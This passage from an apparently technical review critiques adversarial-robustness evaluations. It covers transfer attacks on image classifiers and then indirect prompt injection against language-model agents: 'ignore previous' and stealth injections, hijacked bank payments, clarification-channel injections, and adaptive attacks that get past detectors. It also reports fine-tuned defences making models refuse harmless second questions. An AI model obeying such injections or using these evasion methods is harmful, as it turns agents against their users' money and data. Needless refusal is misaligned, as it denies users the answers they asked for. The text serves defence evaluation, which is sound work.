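| Adversarial training | 8.5% | 12.4% |

The defended network looks about twenty times harder to attack with the ordinary surrogate. With the adversarially trained surrogate, the attack succeeds more often on the defended network than on the undefended one, and the 3.9-point difference is too large to be chance with 5,000 images. The targets differ in size as well as training, so neither row isolates the effect of the defence. But both rows use the same targets, so the change of surrogate must have reversed the order.

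### Why an attack transfers

Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the image. FGSM on the surrogate moves every pixel $i$ by $\epsilon$ in the direction $\operatorname{sign}(g_{s,i})$. For a small budget, this raises the target's loss by about

$$\epsilon \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i} \;=\; \epsilon\, \|g_t\|_1 \, a, \qquad a = \frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}}{\sum_i |g_{t,i}|}$$

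The term $\epsilon \|g_t\|_1$ is the rise in loss that FGSM would cause if the attacker ran it directly on the target. The fit $a$ is 1 if the surrogate gives the right direction for every pixel and about 0 if its directions are unrelated to the target's.

A defence can make the target less sensitive and still improve its fit with a particular surrogate. In an invented example, a direct attack raises the loss by 10 on the undefended model and by 3 on the defended one. Multiplying these figures by the surrogate's fit with each model gives the effect of a transfer attack. A defended surrogate has a fit of 0.1 with the undefended model and 0.5 with the defended one, so its attack raises the loss by 1 on the undefended model and 1.5 on the defended one. An undefended surrogate has fits of 0.4 and 0.05, so its attack raises the loss by 4 and 0.15. An attacker who picks the better surrogate for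 each target therefore achieves 4 without the defence and 1.5 with it. The defence helps against this attacker, but it would seem harmful in an evaluation that used only the defended surrogate.

Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients of their surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. Defended targets had gradients closer to those of defended surrogates than to those of undefended surrogates, even when the networks had very different designs.

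The likely reason is that networks trained in the same way learn to use similar features. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, mapped which pixels most influenced two versions of one network when given an image of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Disrupting the bird's outline should affect any network that uses the outline, whereas changing the texture may affect only networks that use the same texture. A few such maps illustrate this explanation but do not test it.

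How well attacks transfer depends on the surrogate's smoothness as well as on how similar its features are to the target's. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes a trade-off between smoothness and the similarity of the surrogate's gradients to the target's. A smooth model's gradient stays useful farther from the input where it was computed. Adversarial training makes a model smoother but can also make its gradients less like those of other models. Attacks built on a surrogate trained against very small changes may therefore transfer better than those built on an ordinary or a highly robust one.

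### Four combinations of surrogate and target

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks with defended and undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, they attacked 12 undefended and 66 defended models with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, they attacked 68 undefended and 17 defended models with a budget of 4/255. The defended models came from RobustBench. The table gives the average share of all test images that the targets mislabelled, with the increase over the no-attack rate in brackets. The defended surrogate is the one with the median robustness on each dataset.

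| Dataset and surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 5.98% | 12.28% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended surrogate | 77.41% (+71.43) | 14.82% (+2.54) |
| CIFAR-10, defended surrogate | 26.83% (+20.85) | 21.28% (+9.00) |
| ImageNet, no attack | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| ImageNet, undefended surrogate | 57.43% (+33.21) | 30.04% (+1.70) |
| ImageNet, defended surrogate | 32.38% (+8.16) | 32.56% (+4.22) |

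The anomaly appears once in the raw error rates, at 0.18 points on ImageNet with the defended surrogate. Subtracting the errors that the models made without an attack removes it. The defence then has an advantage in every row, but switching to the defended surrogate reduces that advantage from 69 points to 12 on CIFAR-10 and from 32 to 4 on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues also used the least and the most robust defended models as surrogates, and the averages still show no anomaly after the subtraction.

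One attack, LGV, accounts for much of the remaining advantage. It continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate before building adversarial examples. When Djilani and colleagues did this to a robust surrogate, its robust accuracy fell to 0%, so LGV probably attacks from a surrogate that is no longer defended. Without LGV, the defended surrogate adds 12.7 points of error on undefended CIFAR-10 targets and 9.3 on defended ones. On ImageNet the figures are 5.3 and 4.4, so the defence's advantage is less than one point.

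Some individual attacks still show the anomaly after the subtraction. The largest case is AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which added 12.8 points of error on defended targets and 10.6 on undefended ones. But with an undefended surrogate, it added 90.6 points on the undefended targets. With the best attack and surrogate for each group, error on CIFAR-10 rises by 92.5 points for undefended targets and 17.2 for defended ones. On ImageNet, it rises by 46.9 and 8.2 points. The groups contain different models, so differences in design and training data may explain part of these gaps, but probably not most of the 75-point gap on CIFAR-10.

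Fenaux and colleagues also treat the choice of models as a game in which the attacker picks a surrogate, the defender picks a model to deploy, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. For the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet, they calculate that the defender should deploy an undefended model 21.5% of the time. This advice depends on defended targets having a higher error rate than undefended ones (36.4% compared with 34.8%) when the attacker uses the defended surrogate. The attack added fewer errors on the defended targets (8.1 points compared with 10.6), but those targets already made more errors without it. If the payoff counted only the added errors, the defender should always deploy the defended model. Hiding the choice from the attacker lowered the expected error by about one point at most.

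### Adversarially trained surrogates at a large budget

Awad and colleagues report a much larger anomaly. They took 36 network designs, downloaded an ordinary version of each and trained another version adversarially. For the transfer tests, they used both versions of four small designs as surrogates and both versions of eight larger designs as targets. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255, using MIG, which averages gradients over darker copies of the image. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

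| Surrogates | Undefended targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary training | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial training | 26.6% | 13.2% |

With adversarially trained surrogates, the attack left the defended targets with half the accuracy of the undefended ones. The defended targets were less accurate before the attack, and both groups lost about the same number of points (51.2 and 51.7), so the defended targets lost 80% of their original accuracy and the undefended ones 66%. This anomaly remains after accounting for clean accuracy, unlike the ImageNet anomaly in the averages of Fenaux and colleagues. It also remains if the attacker uses the most effective of the eight surrogates against each target, which leaves an average accuracy of 7.1% with the defence and 18.3% without it.

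This is weak evidence that adversarial training does harm, because the attack budget was so large. Awad and colleagues trained their networks against changes of up to 2/255 and attacked them with a budget of 16/255, eight times as large. A white-box PGD attack with a budget of only 5/255 reduced the accuracy of all 36 adversarially trained networks to between 3% and 13%. At 16/255, a white-box attack would probably succeed on nearly every image with or without the defence. The table therefore shows a difference in how much of that vulnerability an attacker can exploit without access to the target.

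MIG may also have been a poor attack on the undefended targets. At the same budget, Djilani and colleagues used LGV with an ordinary surrogate to change an undefended ResNet-50's answer on 99.7% of images. Their surrogate was closely related to the target, which makes transfer easier. But if the best transfer attack succeeds nearly as often against other undefended networks, a defended network cannot be much more vulnerable.

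The studies also differ on which surrogate works best against undefended ImageNet targets. Adversarially trained surrogates did better in tests by Awad and colleagues, while ordinary ones did far better in tests by Fenaux and colleagues and by Djilani and colleagues. The perturbation budget may explain the difference, since Awad and colleagues used 16/255 and the other two groups used 4/255. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) also found that robust surrogates worked better against undefended ImageNet targets at 16/255, where attacks built on one succeeded on 76.0% of images, compared with 44.0% for an ordinary surrogate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks built on a robust surrogate succeeded on 29.1% of images, compared with 83.9% for an ordinary one.

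Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a large budget could matter because a change of 16/255 may damage an image's content enough to lower the accuracy of many models, even if they share no particular weakness. A robust surrogate may be especially good at producing such changes, because smaller ones do not fool it. To separate shared weaknesses from general damage, they recommend a budget of 4/255 and count only images that all the compared models label correctly before the attack.

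The attack's settings can also favour one surrogate over the other. Many transfer attacks use input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. Jiang and Chen found that it raised the ordinary surrogate's success on ImageNet from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered the robust surrogate's from 76.0% to 65.7%. Using it with both surrogates therefore strengthens one attack and weakens the other. If it weakens robust surrogates as much against defended targets, it would make defences look stronger than they are and could hide an anomaly.

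### An ensemble that contains an undefended model

The choice of surrogate can also make a sophisticated defence look worse than a simple one. Djilani and colleagues tested an ensemble that mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one to combine robustness with high clean accuracy. It was among the most robust models in their study when AutoAttack had full access to the model. But at a budget of 4/255, seven transfer attacks built on ordinary surrogates succeeded more often on the ensemble than on any of three networks with plain adversarial training.

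They suggest that the ordinary model inside the ensemble is the cause, because attacks built on ordinary surrogates are likely to fool it too. Their results with MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to repeated FGSM steps, support this. The table compares the ensemble with a small network trained with plain adversarial training and a large one trained with a more elaborate version.

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate | AutoAttack, full access |
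|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 2.0% | 7.6% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 1.0% | 12.4% | 50.5% |
| Swin-L, elaborate adversarial training | 0.5% | 8.9% | 26.0% |

With the ordinary surrogate, the attack succeeds on the ensemble twice as often as on the ResNet-18 and four times as often as on the Swin-L. With the adversarially trained surrogate, the ensemble is the hardest of the three to fool. One would expect this pattern if the ensemble's ordinary half is its weak point against attacks from ordinary surrogates. But the ensemble and the ResNet-18 also differ greatly in size and training, and nobody tested whether removing the ordinary half removes the weakness.

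A larger budget also changes the order of the defences, although Djilani and colleagues write that their findings about them hold at larger budgets. At 16/255, MI-FGSM from an ordinary surrogate succeeded on 6.2% of images against the ensemble and on 10.0% to 12.4% against the three networks with plain adversarial training.

### What one surrogate can establish

Like any other attack, a transfer attack gives only a lower bound on the target's vulnerability, and that bound can be very low if the surrogate is a poor match for the target. Djilani and colleagues tested an attack called BASES against the Swin-L network. It succeeded on 1.3% of images when they built it on ten ordinary models, and on 12.6% when they used robust surrogates.

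Using a single surrogate is especially misleading when comparing defended and undefended models. An undefended surrogate tends to exaggerate the benefit of a defence, as in DEEPSEC, while a defended one can hide the benefit or make it look like harm. Evaluators should build attacks on both kinds of surrogate and compare the strongest result for each target. An attacker with only one attempt has to choose a surrogate in advance, so the strongest result is the highest success rate of any single surrogate. If the attacker can try them all, an image counts as vulnerable when any of them works.

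A defended model's weights may be secret while similar defended models are public. Wang and colleagues tested purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it. They built their attack using one purifier, then tried the altered images on the same classifier with other purifiers, which used filtering, compression or generative models. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of images on average. Anyone relying on such a purifier should therefore assume that an attacker can use a similar one to build an attack.

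Wang and colleagues also use a normalised success rate, which divides the transfer attack's success rate by that of a white-box attack on the same target. This normalised rate can rise even when a defence makes both attacks less successful. Suppose a defence reduces the transfer attack's success rate from 20% to 15% and the white-box attack's from 100% to 30%. The normalised rate then rises from 0.2 to 0.5. It measures how much of a model's vulnerability the transfer attack found, so it cannot show which model is more vulnerable.

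Two surrogates of the same kind may also give different results, because each network starts training from different random weights. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) measures this using 102 CIFAR-10 networks of one design, two as surrogates and 100 as targets. The experiment runs the same attack with identical settings on both surrogates and compares how many of the 100 targets each adversarial example fools. Repeating this with defended and undefended targets would show whether an anomaly of a few points is larger than the difference between two surrogates trained the same way.

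## Prompt-level defences that raised hijack rates in language-model agents

Prompt-level defences, which don't require retraining the model, add instructions to an agent's prompt or mark, rewrite or screen what its tools return. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested six of these defences against indirect prompt injection. On one model, attacks succeeded more often with each of the six than with no defence.

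### Six defences and 576 attacks

A prompt warning tells the agent not to follow instructions in data. The "sandwich" repeats the user's request after the data, so an injected instruction is no longer the last one the agent reads. Spotlighting alters untrusted text, for instance by putting special markers around it, to help the model tell it apart from real instructions. Paraphrasing rewrites the text to try to break injections that depend on exact wording. A keyword filter removes text containing phrases common in attacks, and a judge is a language model that looks for signs of an injection.

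Zhu and colleagues ran the defences in AgentDojo's simulated bank. They paired each of 16 user tasks with each of 9 attacker goals and tested all 144 pairs with four static attacks, giving 576 cases per defence. The direct attack states the attacker's goal as a task, and "ignore previous" also tells the agent to disregard its earlier instructions. InjecAgent hides the goal in retrieved content such as a transaction note, while the stealth attack disguises the goal to get past filters. A case counts as a hijack if the injection makes the agent call the tool the attacker wanted.

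The table converts the percentages for Qwen-3-14B, an open-weight model, back into numbers of hijacks. The last column is a significance test, explained below.

| Defence | Direct (of 144) | Ignore previous (of 144) | InjecAgent (of 144) | Stealth (of 144) | All (of 576) | Hijack rate | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 123 | 117 | 98 | 134 | 472 | 81.94% | |
| Sandwich | 122 | 123 | 106 | 127 | 478 | 82.99% | 0.5 |
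| Judge | 123 | 118 | 109 | 133 | 483 | 83.85% | 0.9 |
| Warning | 126 | 123 | 114 | 134 | 497 | 86.28% | 2.0 |
| Keyword filter | 136 | 118 | 110 | 134 | 498 | 86.46% | 2.1 |
| Paraphrasing | 126 | 121 | 118 | 135 | 500 | 86.81% | 2.3 |
| Spotlighting | 133 | 125 | 117 | 136 | 511 | 88.72% | 3.2 |

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the harm with the sandwich, although it added only six hijacks in 576 cases. Spotlighting added 39.

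Nearly two thirds of the extra hijacks came from InjecAgent, the weakest attack on the undefended agent. The defences changed the number of hijacks from the stealth attack, the strongest, by between −7 and +2. An attacker who could choose the stealth attack would therefore gain almost nothing from any of the defences. The stealth attack hijacked the undefended agent on 134 of the 144 pairs, so at least 93.1% of pairs were vulnerable without a defence, and no defence can have raised the true vulnerability by more than 6.9 points.

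### Which increases could be chance

The $z$ in the table is the difference between the defended rate $\hat p_D$ and the undefended rate $\hat p_U$, divided by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_D - \hat p_U}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{576}+\frac{1}{576}\right)}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the hijack rate across both conditions combined. If a defence has no effect, $z$ falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Making six comparisons increases the likelihood of at least one false positive, so a common correction divides the 5% by six, which raises the threshold to 2.64. The differences for the sandwich and the judge are well within what chance would produce. The warning, the keyword filter and paraphrasing pass only the single-comparison threshold, while spotlighting also passes the corrected one.

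Zhu and colleagues found more hijacks with all six defences, but they compared each defence with the same undefended run, so this is weaker evidence than six independent increases would be. If that run came out low by chance, every defence would look harmful. If the defences had no effect, each of the seven runs would be equally likely to have the fewest hijacks. The undefended run would then come lowest about one time in seven, whereas six independent comparisons would all show increases by chance only one time in 64.

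The test also treats the cases as independent, although each user task appears in 36 of them. If spotlighting makes the agent misread one task, it could add many hijacks at once, which would be evidence about that task rather than about agents in general. If the changes in cases that share a task had a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of the difference would grow by a factor of $1 + 35 \times 0.05 = 2.75$. Spotlighting's $z$ would then fall from 3.2 to about 2.0, below the corrected threshold.

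Using the same cases with and without the defence can also make a comparison more precise, provided the researcher compares them case by case. McNemar's test does this by ignoring every case with the same outcome in both conditions. If $b$ cases are hijacks only with the defence and $c$ only without it, then

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The published totals give $b-c$ but not $b+c$. They do limit $b+c$, because only the 104 cases where the attack failed against the undefended agent can become hijacks. The paired $z$ must be between 3.0 and 6.2 for spotlighting and between 0.4 and 1.3 for the sandwich, so even the most favourable pairing would not make the sandwich's increase significant. The warning, the keyword filter and paraphrasing could each have a $z$ anywhere from about 2 to about 5, and calculating the exact values would require the case-by-case results. A paired test would still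 have to allow for repeated tasks, for instance by resampling whole tasks instead of single cases.

### A filter that should only remove text

The keyword filter is the most puzzling entry in the table, because an agent that reads less of the attacker's text should not be hijacked more often. Of the 26 hijacks the filter added, 25 came from the direct attack and InjecAgent, and only one came from the "ignore previous" attack. One possible explanation is that the filter deleted only the phrases that made an injection look suspicious, which may have made the remaining text more persuasive. But that effect should have been largest in the "ignore previous" attack, which relies on just such a phrase.

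If the filter found nothing to remove in those two attacks, the agent read the same text with and without it. The extra hijacks would come from the agent's own randomness, since language models usually choose each word partly at random. Zhu and colleagues give one rate per condition, report no repeated runs, and don't state the temperature, which controls this randomness. Results varied by several points across sixteen runs of a single image attack in DEEPSEC, and they may also vary for an agent that makes a series of decisions.

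In that case, the filter did nothing and would serve as an accidental control. Spotlighting produced only 13 more hijacks than the filter, which gives a $z$ of about 1.2, so its effect would no longer be clearly distinguishable from chance. Alternatively, the filter may have done more than delete text, for example by leaving a notice where the deleted text had been or changing the format of the tool's output. The result would then apply to that implementation, not to keyword filters in general.

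The hijack rate was also higher with the judge on another model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Attacks succeeded in 561 of 576 cases without a defence and in all 576 with the judge. If the cases were independent, 15 new hijacks and no prevented ones would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But 12 of the 15 involved InjecAgent, and they may come from only a few tasks or goals. A judge that can only block an action cannot cause a hijack, so this increase also points to differences between runs or to something else in the implementation.

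### Little room left at the top

All six defences raised the hijack rate on Qwen-2.5-14B, but by at most 2.6 points, because the undefended rate was already 97.4%. Mistral-7B had 574 hijacks out of 576 without a defence and between 571 and 575 with one, depending on the defence. These results are good evidence that the defences gave no useful protection against the four attacks. They provide very little evidence about whether the defences cause harm, because when nearly every attack already works, a defence that would double the success rate of a weak attack looks the same as a useless one.

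The scoring may contribute to such high rates. AgentDojo originally scored attacks by the final state of the bank, while Zhu and colleagues count calls to the attacker's chosen tool. Paying a bill for the user and paying the attacker can require the same tool. If they compared only tool names, some ordinary payments would count as hijacks, and a defence that kept the agent working on the user's task would appear to make it less safe. Checking the recipient of each payment would rule this out.

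### Distraction, obedience and clearer injections

Zhu and colleagues attribute the increases to "adversarial distraction", but do not test this explanation. In one possible version, extra instructions and markers compete for the model's attention and make it less able to distinguish commands that come from an untrusted source. That could explain why the warning or spotlighting raised hijack rates. It fits the keyword filter poorly, because a filter adds no instructions. It also fits poorly with the sandwich defence, which adds a whole copy of the user's request but had the smallest effect. A researcher could test for distraction by adding harmless text of the same length as the defence. If the hijack rate rose just as much, the length or clutter of the prompt would be responsible.

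A defence might instead make the agent better at following all instructions. Markers that divide a long prompt into clear parts, for example, could help the model find both the user's request and the attacker's command. Such a defence should also help the agent complete more of its ordinary tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that the undefended Qwen-3-14B completed 6 of the 16 user tasks, but they give no such figure for the defended versions, so their results don't show whether this happened.

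The results for undefended models give some reason to doubt that skill at carrying out commands is what limits these attacks. Within the Qwen-3 family, the hijack rate fell from 96.0% for the smallest model to 91.2% for the middle one and 81.9% for the largest. If skill were the limit, we would expect the rate to rise with model size. The attacker only needs the model to call a tool, which even a small model can do. A defence could still make a model more obedient without making it more skilful, and the comparison between sizes cannot rule that out.

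A separate explanation applies to paraphrasing, which is meant to destroy the injection. A competent paraphrase keeps the meaning and may turn an awkward or half-hidden command into a plain one. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in chat models, though its test used openly unsafe user requests, without an agent or an injection. When requests were paraphrased first, five of six models accepted more unsafe requests than they did undefended. The increase was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, from 7.5% to 31.5%, while Phi-3.5-Mini's rate fell slightly, from 31.5% to 30.2%.

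Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing often preserves the harmful intent. This explains why the defence fails, but not why it raises the hijack rate. For that, the paraphrase must also remove something that had made the model refuse, such as a blunt word. In the banking tests, paraphrasing had its largest effect on InjecAgent, adding 20 hijacks, as one would expect if rewriting made a buried instruction more obvious. But spotlighting added 19 hijacks on the same attack and the warning added 16, and neither needs to reword the injection. A low hijack count in the undefended InjecAgent run would explain all three increases.

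### A warning to agents that operate a phone

An earlier result seems to support the idea that warnings can backfire. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate an Android phone by reading its screen. The attacker sends a text message whose notification claims that the agent's task is already complete. The defence is a sentence in the agent's prompt telling it to ignore notifications unrelated to its goal. They tested this defence on five models and four agent designs, and the attack success rate rose for more models than it fell for.

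Their definition of success makes that finding hard to interpret. On task $i$, the attack succeeds if the agent takes fewer steps under attack than in an ordinary run:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{steps}_i^{\text{attack}} < \text{steps}_i^{\text{ordinary}}\big]$$

The metric counts an attack as successful when the agent takes fewer steps than in an ordinary run, on the assumption that a deceived agent stops early. But an agent may also take fewer steps because it chose a better route, or because the number of steps varies between runs of the same task. To measure the defence, Chen and colleagues compared the defended agent's steps under attack with the undefended agent's steps in an ordinary run. If the sentence added as a defence merely makes the agent work more directly, every run it shortens counts as a successful attack. They should have included the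 defence in the ordinary run too.

The same defence looks different when measured by task completion. With the warning, the share of tasks completed under attack rose in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and agent, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 6. Most of these changes are small, and on the benchmark with 61 tasks, one task changes the result by 1.6 percentage points. Completion is also a flawed measure, because some tasks, such as switching on Wi-Fi, were already done when the agent started, so an agent that stopped immediately could receive credit. Neither measure shows that the warning made agents easier to deceive.

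### The same defences in a larger test

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, tested several of the same defences on all four AgentDojo environments. They used 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal per condition and set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness in the model's choice of words. The table shows how many of 15 combinations of attack and model had a different attack success rate with each defence. The combinations pair four attacks from earlier work with four models, except for one pair that could not run.

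| Defence | Fell | Unchanged | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate injection detector | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Repeating the user's request | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 6 | 2 | 7 |

Repeating the user's request, also called the sandwich defence, often helped a great deal. On Llama-3.3-70B, it cut the success rate of an attack that imitates the markers between chat turns from 32.1% to 3.0%. It raised the success rate in two cases, each time by less than one percentage point. The warning also lowered most rates. For the strongest of the four attacks on Qwen3-235B, the rate fell from 37.6% to 14.4%. The warning raised rates in two cases, both on Llama-3.3-70B, so a warning that helps one model may do nothing for another, or perhaps do some harm.

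The detector lowered the rate every time, as one would expect from a defence that only removes text. The increase under Zhu and colleagues' keyword filter therefore looks even more like noise or the result of an unusual implementation.

The results for delimiters, a form of spotlighting, are the best support for the anomaly in the banking tests. On Llama-3.3-70B, delimiters raised the success rate of three of the four attacks, in one case from 22.0% to 26.1%. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, they raised the rate of the strongest attack from 41.8% to 47.7%, or 56 more successes in 949 cases. That difference ($z$ of about 2.6) would be significant on its own but not after a correction for 15 combinations. On GPT-4o-mini, delimiters did nothing or helped slightly. Two groups have now found increases with this kind of defence on different models, so the possibility that markers sometimes help an injection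 deserves a proper test.

Without defences, the direct attack succeeded in 3% to 4% of cases in Lee and colleagues' study, and in 85% to 100% of cases on the three models for which Zhu and colleagues compare defences. Lee and colleagues mostly used newer and larger models, which may explain part of the difference, as may the choice of tasks. But a gap of 80 points between attacks of the same name suggests that the injected text or the scoring differed too. A defence's effect in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to its effect in the other.

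### What fine-tuned defences learn

A developer with access to a model's weights can train it to ignore injections instead of telling it to in the prompt. StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved markers and fine-tunes the model to obey only the text marked as instructions. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of good and bad responses to injected text so that it learns to prefer the good ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that models trained in these ways partly learn what attacks in the training data look like rather than what makes an instruction illegitimate.

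One experiment with harmless prompts put two unrelated exam questions into a single prompt and measured how often the model refused each question. The table shows the refusal rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
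| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Injected instructions usually come late in the training examples, so a model can score well in training by ignoring whatever comes last. Some of this may be intended, since an injection looks like an unexpected second task. Ignoring the second question is still a serious mistake when the user has asked both. Llama 3 answered 5% of the second questions correctly after StruQ training, down from 62%.

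Words associated with attacks had a smaller effect on the fine-tuned models. On 113 harmless prompts containing such words, StruQ raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 7.1% to 12.4%, and SecAlign raised it to 15.9%. On Mistral, StruQ raised the rate from 2.7% to 15.0%, while SecAlign lowered it to zero. The increases of 40 to 50 points that Li and colleagues also report are for two separate filters, ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard, and come from comparing two different sets of prompts. When they removed the suspicious words from the same prompts, the filters' refusal rates fell by 30 and 11 points.

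These experiments contain no attacks, so they cannot show that fine-tuning made a model easier to hijack, but they do suggest how it might. A model that relies on position should catch a late injection but may miss an early one, and if the user's real request comes after the injection, the model may reject the request instead. Adding a sandwich could make this worse, because it repeats the request in the position the model has learned to reject, though Li and colleagues did not test this combination. A shortcut that only causes the model to miss injections would leave it about as vulnerable as before. To raise the hijack rate, the shortcut must make the model favour the attacker's text.

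### Asking the user for clarification

Developers also encourage agents to ask about unclear requests instead of guessing. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined whether this practice helps attackers. They took 728 pairs of task and attacker goal from AgentDojo and deleted one detail from each user request, such as a date or a recipient, so that the agent had to ask for it. In the ordinary condition, the injection arrived in a tool's output. In the clarification condition, it arrived in the answer to the agent's question, together with the missing detail.

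The attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 34.0% on OpenAI's o3, from 2.2% to 35.7% on Gemini-3-Flash and from 11.1% to 63.1% on Kimi K2.5. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both conditions. The increases are far too large to be due to chance, but two things changed at once. The agent had asked a question, and the attacker's text reached it by a different route.

Sehwag and colleagues separated the effect of asking a question from the effect of the injection route by keeping the route the same. When the injection came from an ordinary tool, asking a question made little difference. The success rate rose by 2.3 to 5.0 points on the Gemini models, hardly changed on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and fell on DeepSeek V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. When the injection came in a message from the user, the effects were large, ranging from a rise of 25.4 points on Qwen3-32B to a fall of 20.1 points on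 Claude Opus 4.7. They used exact McNemar tests on matched cases, and the results of Zhu and colleagues would need the same kind of test.

Most of the increase on models like o3 therefore seems to come from delivering the injection as an answer to the agent's own question, which agents treat as likely to contain something they should act on. The wording may also have helped, because each injected answer was written to fit the question. An attacker who plants text in a document beforehand cannot do this.

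Asking questions gives an attacker a new opening only if the attacker can influence the answers. Sehwag and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The agent may ask in a shared chat channel where anybody can reply, or the user may copy an answer from a document that the attacker has altered. Adding a filter for suspicious text lowered the success rate of attacks through this route from 35.7% to 27.0% on Gemini-3-Flash and from 24.3% to 12.3% on Gemini-3.1-Pro.

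## Adaptive attacks on defended agents compared with static attacks on undefended ones

The banking tests used the same fixed attacks with and without each defence. Some studies instead fit a new attack to the defended agent and compare its success rate with that of an older, fixed attack on the undefended one.

### Eight defences and two baselines

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small agents on 100 cases in which a tool returns text containing a malicious instruction. In half of the cases, the attacker wants the agent to take a directly harmful action, such as making a payment, and in the other half, to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. One agent used Vicuna-7B, a chat model prompted to use tools, and the other used Llama3-8B, fine-tuned for tool use.

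Eight defences were tested on Vicuna-7B. Three were detectors: a trained classifier, a language model that answers yes or no, and a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable. Four changed the prompt, using a warning, delimiters, sandwich prompting or paraphrasing, and the last was adversarial fine-tuning. Delimiters and sandwich prompting did not fit Llama3-8B's fixed conversation format, so only the other six defences were tested on that agent.

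Without a defence, the original injections succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna-7B and 9% on Llama3-8B. Zhan and colleagues then attacked each defended agent, using their full access to the weights of the agent and the defence. They used gradients to search for extra text that would make the agent call the attacker's tool and, where there was a detector, evade it. These adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence on both agents.

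A success rate above 50% far exceeds the Llama3-8B baseline of 9%, but does not necessarily exceed the Vicuna-7B baseline of 56%. Zhan and colleagues write that the adaptive attacks had higher success rates than attacks without a defence. On Vicuna-7B, the adaptive attacks succeeded in 76% of cases against the perplexity filter, 79% against paraphrasing, and 79% on average across all eight defences. Adversarial fine-tuning had a lower rate than the other defences attacked with the same kind of search, so its rate is the most likely to be close to the baseline. With 100 cases per condition, a rate below about 70% would not differ significantly from 56%.

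### Two changes at once

In these results, attacks succeeded more than five times as often against the Llama3-8B agent with any of the six defences as against the undefended agent. But the defended agents faced text optimised with access to their weights, while the undefended agent faced only a plain malicious instruction, so the difference doesn't show that the defences made the agent easier to attack.

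Write $m$ for a measured success rate, with $S$ or $A$ for a static or adaptive attack and $U$ or $D$ for the undefended or defended agent. There are four possible measurements, and the comparison above uses two of them, $m_{A,D}$ and $m_{S,U}$. Adding and subtracting a third gives

$$m_{A,D} - m_{S,U} = (m_{A,D} - m_{A,U}) + (m_{A,U} - m_{S,U})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the defence when both agents face an adaptive attack. The second is what the attacker gains from adapting when there is no defence. If the second bracket is large, the left side can be positive even when the defence helps. To separate the two effects, we need $m_{A,U}$, the success rate of an adaptive attack on the undefended agent.

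Other figures from Zhan and colleagues give a minimum for the missing success rate of adaptive attacks on undefended agents. Like AgentDojo's detector, the perplexity filter only blocks text, so any attack that gets past it should also work without it. The adaptive attack got past the filter and hijacked Llama3-8B in 61 of 100 cases and Vicuna-7B in 76. Apart from any randomness in the agents' answers, an adaptive attacker could therefore succeed at least that often with no defence.

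The adaptive attack succeeded against paraphrasing in 54% of cases on Llama3-8B and 79% on Vicuna-7B. Paraphrasing seemed to raise the success rate by 45 and 23 points, respectively, when compared with the original injections. Compared with the new minimums, the rate under paraphrasing is seven points lower on one agent and three points higher on the other, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

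### All four measurements for one agent

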